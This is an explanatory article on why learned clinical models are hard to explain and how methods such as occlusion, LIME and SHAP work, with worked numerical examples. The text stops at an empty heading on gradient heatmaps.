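# Explainable Clinical Algorithms: Why Learned Models Are Hard to Explain and What Development Frameworks Achieve

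## What does it mean to explain a clinical algorithm?

A clinical algorithm is a rule or model that turns data about a patient into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation that clinicians use in care. The oldest are short enough to print on a pocket card. Many newer ones are models that a computer has fitted to thousands of past cases. Some of these are black box models, which are too complex for a person to follow from input to output, even with access to every number inside. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people a usable account of how such models reach their outputs. Medicine is one of the main fields where XAI is tested, because the outputs help decide who gets a scan, a drug or an ambulance, and because a doctor who acts on an output has to answer for the result.

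Researchers wanted clinical algorithms to be explainable before learned models made this difficult. MYCIN, an early 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis because people had written those rules.

### From points scores to language models

Some of the simplest clinical algorithms are points scores that a clinician adds up by hand. Doctors use rules such as YEARS to decide which patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, should have a CT scan, because the scan is costly and carries risks. Anyone can follow the rule, but it still involves judgement. In *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine*, Gniadek, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out that the score depends heavily on whether the clinician thinks an embolism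 is the most likely diagnosis.

A regression gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) discusses one that Song and colleagues built at a military hospital in Beijing to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover within 12 months. It has only nine inputs: the cause of the condition, the patient's age, how long the condition has lasted, and several functional MRI measures of brain activity. In external validation, a test on patients from places or times not used to build the model, 88% of its predictions were correct.

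A decision tree is a branching series of questions, so a clinician can trace a patient's route through it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a British tool for diagnosing adult ADHD that combines such a tree with rules drawn from national guidance and an expert's advice. Developers who work with health records often combine hundreds of trees into an ensemble, in which each tree adds a vote or a small correction. Although each tree is still readable, nobody can keep track of how several hundred add up to a prediction.

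A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a network on chest X-rays that had 6,963,081 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Networks can also process speech. In Copenhagen, a system transcribed emergency calls as they came in and alerted the dispatcher when the words suggested a cardiac arrest (Hildt). The newest kind of network is the large language model, a very large network that takes free text, such as clinical notes or a doctor's question, and generates a written answer.

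Except for the rules that people write by hand, all of these come from training. Developers collect past cases together with the right answer for each, called the label. The computer calculates an output for every case, compares it with the label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Trees are built one question at a time, also to reduce the error. Zech and colleagues trained on 70% of the patients from two hospital systems, used another 10% to choose settings and decide when to stop, and kept 20% to test the result. A prediction is the model's output for a new patient, and it can be about the present as well as the future. For example, the model might predict that an X-ray shows pneumonia with probability 0.8, and people then choose the threshold at which a probability counts as a yes. Any pattern that goes along with the label will lower the error in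 training, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

### Four things people mean by "explainable"

A developer who calls an algorithm explainable may mean that the model itself is readable. The coma model is interpretable in this sense, since a person can look at its nine weights and see what each input contributes.

The claim may instead be that a separate method can explain one output after the model is trained, which is called a post hoc explanation. Hildt describes a team that trained three different networks to grade dementia from brain scans, then used LIME, a popular post hoc method, to mark the brain regions behind each classification. The marked regions only partly overlapped from one network to the next. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, because a doctor would expect the same disease to show up in the same places. The marked regions alone don't show whether the networks relied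 on different parts of the brain or whether LIME, which only approximates the model it explains, described some of the networks badly.

For some people, explaining a clinical algorithm means describing its general behaviour, such as which inputs matter most across all patients or how the predicted risk changes with age. Song and colleagues estimated the relative importance of each of their nine inputs, and developers can do something similar for a black box model.

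Finally, "explainable" can refer to documentation of the data and testing. Nyrup and Robinson cite Sendak and colleagues, who built and deployed a tool to detect sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The clinicians had little interest in why a patient had sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data went into the model, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support. This information does not explain how the model arrived at any particular alert.

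Authors disagree on which of these to call "explainability". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reserves "interpretability" for readable models and "explainability" for post hoc methods. Hildt uses "explainability" for both. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into terms people can understand, which excludes documentation. A hospital that buys an "explainable" product should therefore find out which sense the vendor means, since a product can satisfy one and fail the other three.

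### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Developers want explanations so that they can find faults. In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. They then drew heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. The heatmaps often highlighted the laterality markers, the small labels in an X-ray that indicate left or right, whose style differed between the two collections. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. *Explanatory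 Interactive Machine Learning* reports a similar fault in another COVID-19 classifier, which relied on a printed letter R. These classifiers had learned shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

Clinicians, by contrast, must decide whether to rely on one output for one patient. In a randomised trial of the Copenhagen system, the model recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer of them, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this could have played an essential part in the result. This is a reasonable guess, but no study has looked into why the dispatchers passed over the alerts, and the many false alarms or a lack of training might explain it equally well.

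The kind of explanation that would help a clinician also varies. Gniadek and colleagues sort explanations by their content. An explanation may give a statistical confidence, which the clinician has to weigh against the risks of acting. It may compare the patient to a group of past patients, and the clinician has to judge whether the comparison is fair. Or it may link the output to a known mechanism of disease, and the clinician can check that link against medical knowledge.

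Patients want to understand decisions about themselves. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. They generally favoured AI in health care but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead the decisions. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a survey of heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, found high expectations of transparency and little support for leaving decisions to algorithms. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, respondents chose between hypothetical systems. Physician responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, an explanation for 27.3% and the system's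 performance for only 6.6%. Performance would probably have counted for more if any of the systems had performed worse than a physician. All three surveys record what people say they want, which is weaker evidence than observing what an explanation does for them.

Regulators need to check manufacturers' claims, and Lago and colleagues argue that a standard way to assess explanations would let them compare products objectively. Explanations can also affect whether software is regulated as a medical device at all. In the United States, one condition for exemption is that professionals can "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations.

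One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that an explanation written for manufacturers and auditors is almost useless to a doctor without a technical background, and that one simple enough for patients is of little use to the doctor either. Specialists also differ in what they need. An endoscopist may need the location of a lesion and the features that support or count against each diagnosis, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, and a pathologist needs traceable evidence in the tissue.

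### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson offer a definition that accommodates this variety. In their view, which they call explanatory pragmatism, explaining means conveying information to an audience so that the audience understands. Understanding something means being able to draw the inferences one needs. For example, a person who has memorized a computer manual but cannot work out why the machine has stopped does not understand computers.

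A model or prediction is explainable by a given explainer to a given audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience what it needs to draw the relevant inferences about that model or prediction. Which inferences are relevant depends on the purposes of the people discussing the model, which may differ from what the audience wants. Without an audience and a purpose, we cannot say whether a model is explainable. Applying the definition therefore means settling, in order, who the audience is and why they need to understand, which inferences they must be able to make, what information would let them do so, and who will supply it. Two people who disagree about whether a model is explainable to patients may be disagreeing about what patients ought to be able to do.

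Nyrup and Robinson judge the coma model highly explainable for neuroscientists who want to build on the work, because its nine inputs are things neuroscientists already study and the correlations are easy to compare with earlier findings.

Suppose a physician must decide whether to use the model, without further testing, in a hospital whose patients differ from those in Beijing and Guangzhou. She has to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. Some of the most important inputs measure activity in the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas, and researchers have linked that activity to childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, meditation and cognitive decline. It is unknown whether such differences between patients would make the predictions less accurate. A physician at the bedside also needs to know how to combine a prediction with other evidence. If a blood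 enzyme also correlates with recovery, for example, its value as evidence depends on its source. If the brain activity in the model produces the enzyme, a positive blood test adds little to a positive prediction, but if the enzyme has a separate source, the two together are much stronger evidence. The nine weights contain no information on this. The model is only partly explainable for both purposes, and simplifying it would not help, because the missing knowledge is about the brain. Song and colleagues' claim of "good interpretability" is therefore incomplete for these physicians, although it is true for another audience.

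This framework may accept too much as a good explanation. If relatives of a coma patient believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then the framework counts the position of the stars as a good explanation of the prediction. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that truth is nearly always among the purposes of a medical conversation, and that giving relatives only a comforting story would be paternalistic. Their reply seems right, but it also shows that the framework brings disagreements about purposes into the open without resolving them. They also argued for their verdicts on the coma model without observing physicians using it.

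### Fidelity, plausibility, consistency and usefulness

Once the audience and purpose are clear, the next step is to judge whether an explanation is good. Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but do not speak for it in the paper, propose four criteria for judging explanations in medical imaging.

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation of the image or a small difference in X-ray dose. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a clinical expert expects. For a heatmap, one measure is the area it shares with a radiologist's outline of the lesion, divided by the total area the two cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Fidelity, also called faithfulness or truthfulness, is how correctly the explanation describes what the model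 did. If a method ranks one feature as most important, removing that feature should change the output more than removing any other. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps its user do the clinical task better or faster.

The COVID-19 markers show why fidelity and plausibility need separate names. A heatmap that highlights a text marker in the corner of an X-ray is implausible, since no radiologist looks there for signs of infection. But if the model uses the marker, the heatmap is faithful and gives developers the information they need. For the same model and image, a second method might highlight the lungs. Radiologists would find that explanation convincing, but it would be false. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such plausible but unfaithful explanations deceive users about how the model works.

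Clinicians are especially exposed to the risk that an explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats plausibility as the means by which doctors catch errors. They distrust an output when its explanation makes no medical sense, but this check works only if the explanation is faithful.

Lago and colleagues propose testing explanations for consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and asking medical experts to judge the usefulness of only those that pass all three. This order saves money on human studies, but it is open to question because a heatmap that exposes a model's shortcut would fail the plausibility test before anyone had checked its fidelity. They also advise judging plausibility and fidelity independently, which is better advice for a developer looking for faults.

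An explanation could also meet all the FDA scientists' definitions without making clear where the system's knowledge ends, for instance that a blurred image leaves it uncertain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes this among its four principles, which *The Right to Explanation in AI* summarises. Another of the four, that an explanation should correctly describe how the system reached its conclusion, is the same as fidelity.

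Usefulness is the only criterion that researchers cannot assess from stored data. To test it, they need clinicians to do the task with and without the explanation under realistic working conditions. A dispatcher on an emergency call has a few seconds to look at a screen, so an explanation that takes a minute to read is useless to her, however faithful it is.

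## Why do complex learned models resist explanation?

The chest X-ray network that Zech and colleagues trained has nearly seven million parameters, and a radiologist could read every one without learning why the network classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that we can write out everything a neural network computes without making it interpretable. They call a model interpretable if a person can understand the cause of a prediction. The obstacles to this understanding are the model's size, the way its inputs interact, internal features that have no clinical name, inputs that carry the same information, and the loss of detail in any summary.

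### Secrecy is a separate problem

Some models can't be inspected only because their owners will not publish them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for these and for models that are too complicated to follow. Its main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, with more than 130 factors. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company released it, but this evidence is indirect because outsiders have not seen the formula.

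Disclosing the model would remove this kind of opacity, but it would not make the X-ray network easier to explain. Researchers with a published network at least know its inputs and can run it on any case, while outsiders may be unable to run a secret model at all. A company that wants to protect its model also has a reason to make it complicated, because competitors can easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs. A hospital that cannot get an explanation from a vendor should therefore ask whether the vendor is unable to give one or unwilling.

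### Size

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict test, in which a person can follow a model only if she could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, given the inputs and the parameters. The table applies this test to a ten-item points score, an ensemble of 300 trees with six yes/no questions in a row in each, and the X-ray network. The table assumes that she does one step per second without rest.

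| Model | Questions or numbers in the model | Steps for one patient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-item score | 10 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 300 trees | 18,900 | 2,100 | 35 minutes |
| X-ray network | 6,963,081 | at least 6,963,081 | at least 80 days |

The figures for the network are minimums because image networks reuse many of their weights at every position in the picture.

Developers who want doctors to apply a rule at the bedside stay near the top of this table. In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a project on children with blunt torso injuries, the developers allowed fewer than ten logical steps per rule. According to psychological research that Rudin cites, a person can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two.

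A person could trace one prediction through all 300 trees in 35 minutes. She would end up with 300 routes and 300 small numbers that add up to the output, but she would still struggle to say what about the patient mattered. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented one of the main methods for building such ensembles, graded a single tree A+ for interpretability and a forest of 100 trees F (Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*).

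How easily people can follow a model depends more on its size than its type. Lipton points out that a regression with a very large number of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A vendor's assurance that a model is only a regression therefore doesn't show that people can understand it.

### Interaction

In a points score, a given answer adds the same number of points for every patient, but in an ensemble or a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of serious bleeding for patients who take a certain drug and have kidney failure, but a 2% risk for patients with only one of these factors or neither. The extra 28 percentage points come from the combination. Crediting 14 to the drug and 14 to kidney failure would hide the fact that the drug adds nothing to the predicted risk for a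 patient with healthy kidneys. Imrie and colleagues see this as a limitation of feature attributions, which typically try to isolate the importance of each input even though inputs often act jointly.

With n yes/no inputs there are 2^n possible combinations, and a model can in principle give each its own output. At one per second, a person could check all 1,024 combinations of ten inputs in about 17 minutes, but the roughly 1.07 billion combinations of 30 inputs would take 34 years. People can read a purely additive model with 30 inputs because just 31 numbers, a baseline and 30 weights, determine all its outputs. Breiman puts the number of terms at about 40,000 once the model also includes products of up to four inputs.

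2^n is an upper limit, and many models probably contain only a few strong interactions. But someone has to examine a black box to find out whether it is one of these models. Test data alone can't show this, because no hospital has the billion different patients needed to cover every combination. Most combinations will never occur, but those missing from the test data are a concern if they later turn up in another hospital.

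### Features without clinical names

A neural network calculates many intermediate values between its input and its output. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and, in most modern designs for images, replaces a negative result with zero. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive meaning. A decision tree's check of whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 has such a meaning, but the calculation in a unit in the middle of a network usually doesn't.

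Training only reduces the network's error, so a unit need not represent fluid around the lung or anything else a radiologist would name. One unit might respond to the edge of a rib, a certain graininess in the image and part of the heart's outline. The evidence for fluid might lie in a pattern across hundreds of units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Developers can test whether the network represents a concept by comparing its internal values for images with and without that concept. But Imrie and colleagues caution that such tests generally do not measure how much the concept contributes to the prediction.

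Even a single weight has no fixed meaning. If a unit replaces negative results with zero, doubling every weight and constant that feeds into it and halving every weight that leads out of it doesn't change the network's output for any possible patient. A large weight is therefore no sign that the value it multiplies is important.

Ensembles built from small corrections have a similar problem. Developers fit each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, so the 200th tree corrects what the first 199 got wrong and makes little sense without them.

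A model with a readable form can also have inputs that mean little to a clinician. Lipton observes that linear models often match the accuracy of networks only after developers have heavily processed the inputs. The clinician can then see the weight on each input but may not know what the input represents. A network usually starts from raw or lightly processed data, which she can at least recognise.

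### Correlated inputs and the Rashomon effect

Suppose blood tests A and B always give the same value, x. A regression that includes both adds w₁x + w₂x to the risk score, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x, so only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. Weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 10 and −6 all give identical results. With the first pair only test A seems to matter, with the second only test B, and with the third a higher value of test B seems to protect the patient. We cannot determine from the data which pair is right. Real tests rarely match exactly, but when two are closely correlated, very different weights can still give almost the same predictions. Rudin notes that this happens even in basic least squares regression, so it is not limited to black boxes.

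Different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. If a statistician picks five of 30 variables for a regression, there are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test cases, and each gave a different picture of the data.

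Researchers now define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error exceeds the best model's by no more than a small tolerance.

Breiman's medical example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables each. A Stanford doctor had earlier identified four variables as important. When the statisticians Diaconis and Efron redrew the data 500 times and repeated a similar selection, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman then grew a random forest, which had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression. It ranked variables 12 and 17 as the most important. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they were highly correlated. A selection procedure that picks one therefore tends to leave out the other, which explains the unstable results.

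Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the disease. The gap between his forest and the regression is about eight patients, which is weak support for such a broad claim. The interchangeable variables are better evidence, and they should worry anyone who reads an explanation, because a doctor told that variable 12 was behind a patient's high risk would not know that an equally good model could have relied on variable 17.

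The differences also affect individual patients. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same case. Their explanations may differ even when their predictions agree, according to earlier work reviewed in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a "Rashomon quartet", four models with almost identical performance on an artificial dataset but very different explanations. The explanation a clinician sees may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the developers kept.

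The features a model uses to make a prediction need not be the causes of the patient's illness. In Lipton's example of a regression model for flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He also describes a pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of these models would mislead a doctor who took such patterns for causes.

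The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. She expects less of it in image recognition, because a picture of a chair always has the same correct label. Medical images fit this distinction less neatly, because radiologists can disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Rudin also considers the variety of models useful, since it lets experts choose the one they find easiest to read.

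### What a summary leaves out

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes in her 2018 paper. She treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would equal the original, so the hospital could use it instead, and the original would have been interpretable all along. The explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor doesn't know whether her patient is one of them.

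An explanation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data. A model can therefore reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

Rudin's objection applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to those that claim less. One such limited explanation is "if this patient's heart rate had been below 100 and everything else the same, the model would not have raised a sepsis alert." Anyone who can run the model can check this statement, and it can be completely correct even though it omits nearly everything about the model. Imrie and colleagues list questions that different people ask, and many need only a partial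 answer of this kind. A patient may want to know what she could change to alter the prediction, and a clinician may want to know which past patients were similar. A regulator who asks what equation could replace the model needs an imitation of the whole model, so Rudin's objection applies in full.

Rudin's appendix gives an example of a short but exact reason. A lender's model consists of hundreds of rules and refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of them. A refused applicant needs to see only the rule she met, which fully justifies the refusal whatever the other rules contain, but this works because of the model's form. To show that two particular findings always trigger an alert in a black box with 30 yes/no inputs, a developer who checked case by case would have to try all 2^28 combinations of the other inputs, about 268 million. Broad statements about a black box therefore tend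 to be approximate.

Doctors can use imperfect tests because they know roughly how often a test fails and in which patients. Developers can measure the same things for an explanation that imitates a model, so Rudin goes too far when she concludes that nobody can trust explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time. The greater danger is mistaking a partial explanation for a full one. As Imrie and colleagues point out, an input that a counterfactual explanation leaves unchanged may still affect the prediction.

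### One word for several aims

How much these obstacles matter depends on what people want from an explanation. Lipton complains that "interpretability" covers several different aims. He lists trust, discovering causes, confidence that a model will work in new settings, useful information for people making decisions, and fairness. In his view, people ask for interpretability when the score used to judge a model leaves out something they care about.

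If trusting a model only means being confident that it predicts well, good test results are enough and an explanation adds nothing. For a researcher looking for causes, the main obstacle is correlated inputs, and a ten-item score that she can read in seconds may be no better than a neural network. A doctor who wants useful information might be satisfied with a few similar past cases, even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. For someone checking for racial bias, high overall accuracy offers little assurance that a model treats groups fairly. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to show that it is interpretable in the sense they mean.

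He also warns against setting a standard that people could not meet. Nobody can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain, and the way she explains a diagnosis afterwards may differ from the way she reached it. He thinks some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match human ability on complex tasks.

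## How do the common explanation methods work?

Most post hoc methods examine a black box model in one of two ways. Some change a patient's data, run the model again and track how the output changes. Others examine the values a network calculates along the way, which requires access to the inside of the network. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, and counts 101 uses of explanation methods. Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps, was the most common, with 20 uses, followed by SHAP, which gives each input a share of the output, with nine.

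A very small model can show how the methods differ. Suppose it predicts a hospital patient's risk of needing intensive care within a day. Its two yes/no inputs are low blood pressure and high lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 5% | 20% |
| Low blood pressure | 15% | 50% |

An alarm goes off at a risk of 25% or more. Our patient has both signs, so her predicted risk is 50%. The table describes this model completely, so we can check each explanation against it.

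### Occlusion

The simplest experiment removes one input and measures how far the output falls. For an image, the software covers a small patch with a grey square, runs the model again and records the drop in the score for the diagnosis. It repeats this for every patch of the image. The clinician sees a heatmap in which the brightest patches are the ones that lowered the score most when covered.

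For the patient with two signs, occlusion removes an input by setting it to normal. With normal blood pressure, her predicted risk would fall by 30 points, from 50% to 20%, and with normal lactate it would fall by 35 points, to 15%. These drops add up to 65 points, although her risk is only 45 points higher than that of a patient with neither sign. The extra 20 points are the interaction between the two signs, which occlusion counts twice because it disappears when either sign is removed.

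Occlusion can also miss evidence. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia whenever either lung has a shadow. If a patient has shadows in both, covering one lung at a time doesn't change the prediction, so the heatmap stays blank.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many inputs at once in different combinations. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

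1. The software divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a note or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
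4. It fits a linear model g to the outputs of the black box f by minimising the weighted squared error, Σ weight × (f − g)², and lets only a small number of parts count.

The clinician sees a short list of parts with their weights. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. With 5,000 copies, calculating an explanation took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

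Our patient has only four possible versions. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives 20 points to blood pressure and 25 to lactate. The version with neither sign is the furthest from her, and if σ is so small that this version hardly counts, the fit gives about 30 and 35. The clinician would see different explanations of the same prediction depending on σ, which the display doesn't show.

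Neither line fully describes the model. The equal-weight line predicts 45% for a patient whose risk is 50%, and the other predicts −15% for a patient with neither sign. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear explanation may fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggest showing the user how well the line fits. The choice of parts can also limit the explanation. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels photographs as retro because of their sepia tone. Two runs can also give different weights because the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against ignoring this uncertainty.

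### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this method to models under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and a reference prediction.

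Shapley's method starts with a reference patient who has neither sign and a risk of 5%. It changes her inputs one at a time to those of the real patient and credits each input with the resulting change in risk. The credit depends on the order in which the inputs change, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

| Order | Low blood pressure | High lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 10 | 35 | 45 |
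| Lactate first | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 25 | 45 |

For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example, it is always one half.

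Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. A missing input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its share must not fall.

The exact calculation requires the output for every combination of inputs, about a billion for 30 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore takes a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model to them, much as LIME does. The main difference is the weights, which force the linear model to match the output exactly for both the patient and the reference. In the example, the linear model must give 5% for the reference and 50% for the patient, and the best fit again gives contributions of 20 and 25 percentage points.

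Clinicians usually see SHAP values in a waterfall plot, a row of bars that lead from the reference risk to the patient's risk. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, one patient's SHAP values add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which the guide describes as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. The plot needs a clearly labelled scale because a reader who confuses the drop of 19 percentage points with the relative drop of 36% would misjudge the patient's risk.

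### The hidden interaction

The waterfall plot for our patient would show a bar of 20 and a bar of 25. Each includes ten points from the interaction, but the plot doesn't show this. A model with no interaction would produce identical bars for this patient if it gave 5% with neither sign, 25% with low blood pressure only, 30% with high lactate only and 50% with both. In the original model, correcting either sign would bring the predicted risk below 25% and stop the alarm, but in the other model the alarm would continue until both were normal.

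*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension of Shapley values that developers can use to calculate interactions separately. For our patient, this gives 10 points for blood pressure, 15 for lactate and 20 for the combination. The open-source toolbox *shapiq* (2024) calculates interactions for groups of any size, but its developers warn that users may be overloaded and misread the results. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) shorten the list by grouping inputs that interact strongly and giving each group a single number. Our patient's two signs would then share one bar of 45 points, which is accurate but no longer shows the clinician how much either sign contributes alone.

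Even a separate number for the interaction can be ambiguous. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), a negative value can mean either that two inputs substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. To a doctor, these are very different situations. The first is like running two tests for the same infection, and the second is like giving a drug that cancels the effect of another.

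### Compared with whom?

The shares of 20 and 25 come from comparing the patient with a reference patient who has neither sign. A different reference would give different shares for the same patient and model.

| Reference | Reference risk | Low blood pressure | High lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with neither sign | 5% | 20 | 25 |
| Patient with high lactate only | 20% | 30 | 0 |
| Patient with low blood pressure only | 15% | 0 | 35 |
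| Average of all patients on the ward | 12% | 17 | 21 |

If the reference patient also has high lactate, lactate can't explain why our patient's risk is higher, so its attribution is zero. The last row assumes a ward where 70% of patients have neither sign, 10% have only the first, 10% have only the second and 10% have both.

SHAP commonly uses an average like this one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the resulting shares as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. The paper notes that there may be no possible case for which the model outputs that average. On our imaginary ward, the average is 12%, but the model only gives patients risks of 5%, 15%, 20% or 50%.

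Developers can also use a healthy patient as the reference. The reference in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) gives each clinical input the value expected of an average healthy patient, because a reading such as blood pressure indicates risk only when it departs from normal. This reference suits a doctor who wants to know why a patient is at risk at all. In intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings, comparing a patient with others in intensive care would be more helpful for deciding whom to see first. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, and notes that an input's share can change sign when the reference changes.

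Lundberg and Lee ran a test with a made-up sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom +1 when the comparison is a healthy patient, but it gives the fever −3 when the comparison is a patient with only a cough. People who divided up the score by hand agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME, so SHAP's division seems natural. But a doctor could easily misread the fever's +1 to mean that the score would fall if the fever went away, when it would rise from 2 to 5.

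When the reference is a whole population, the shares also depend on which patients supply the missing values. Suppose that at one step of the calculation only the patient's low blood pressure is known. The software can fill in lactate values from all patients or only from those with low blood pressure. If it uses only the second group, blood pressure can get a share even in a model that uses lactate alone, because these patients probably have higher lactate. If it uses all patients, an unused input gets no share, but the software has to run the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in real people. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that this choice changes the nature of the shares as well as their size.

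A clinician can't infer any of these choices from the bars. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical doctor whose intuitive readings of SHAP depend on assumptions about the model that may be false. It proposes adding a card to the explanation to help her check whether her readings are justified. A SHAP plot should at least be labeled with its reference population.

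### Heatmaps from gradients

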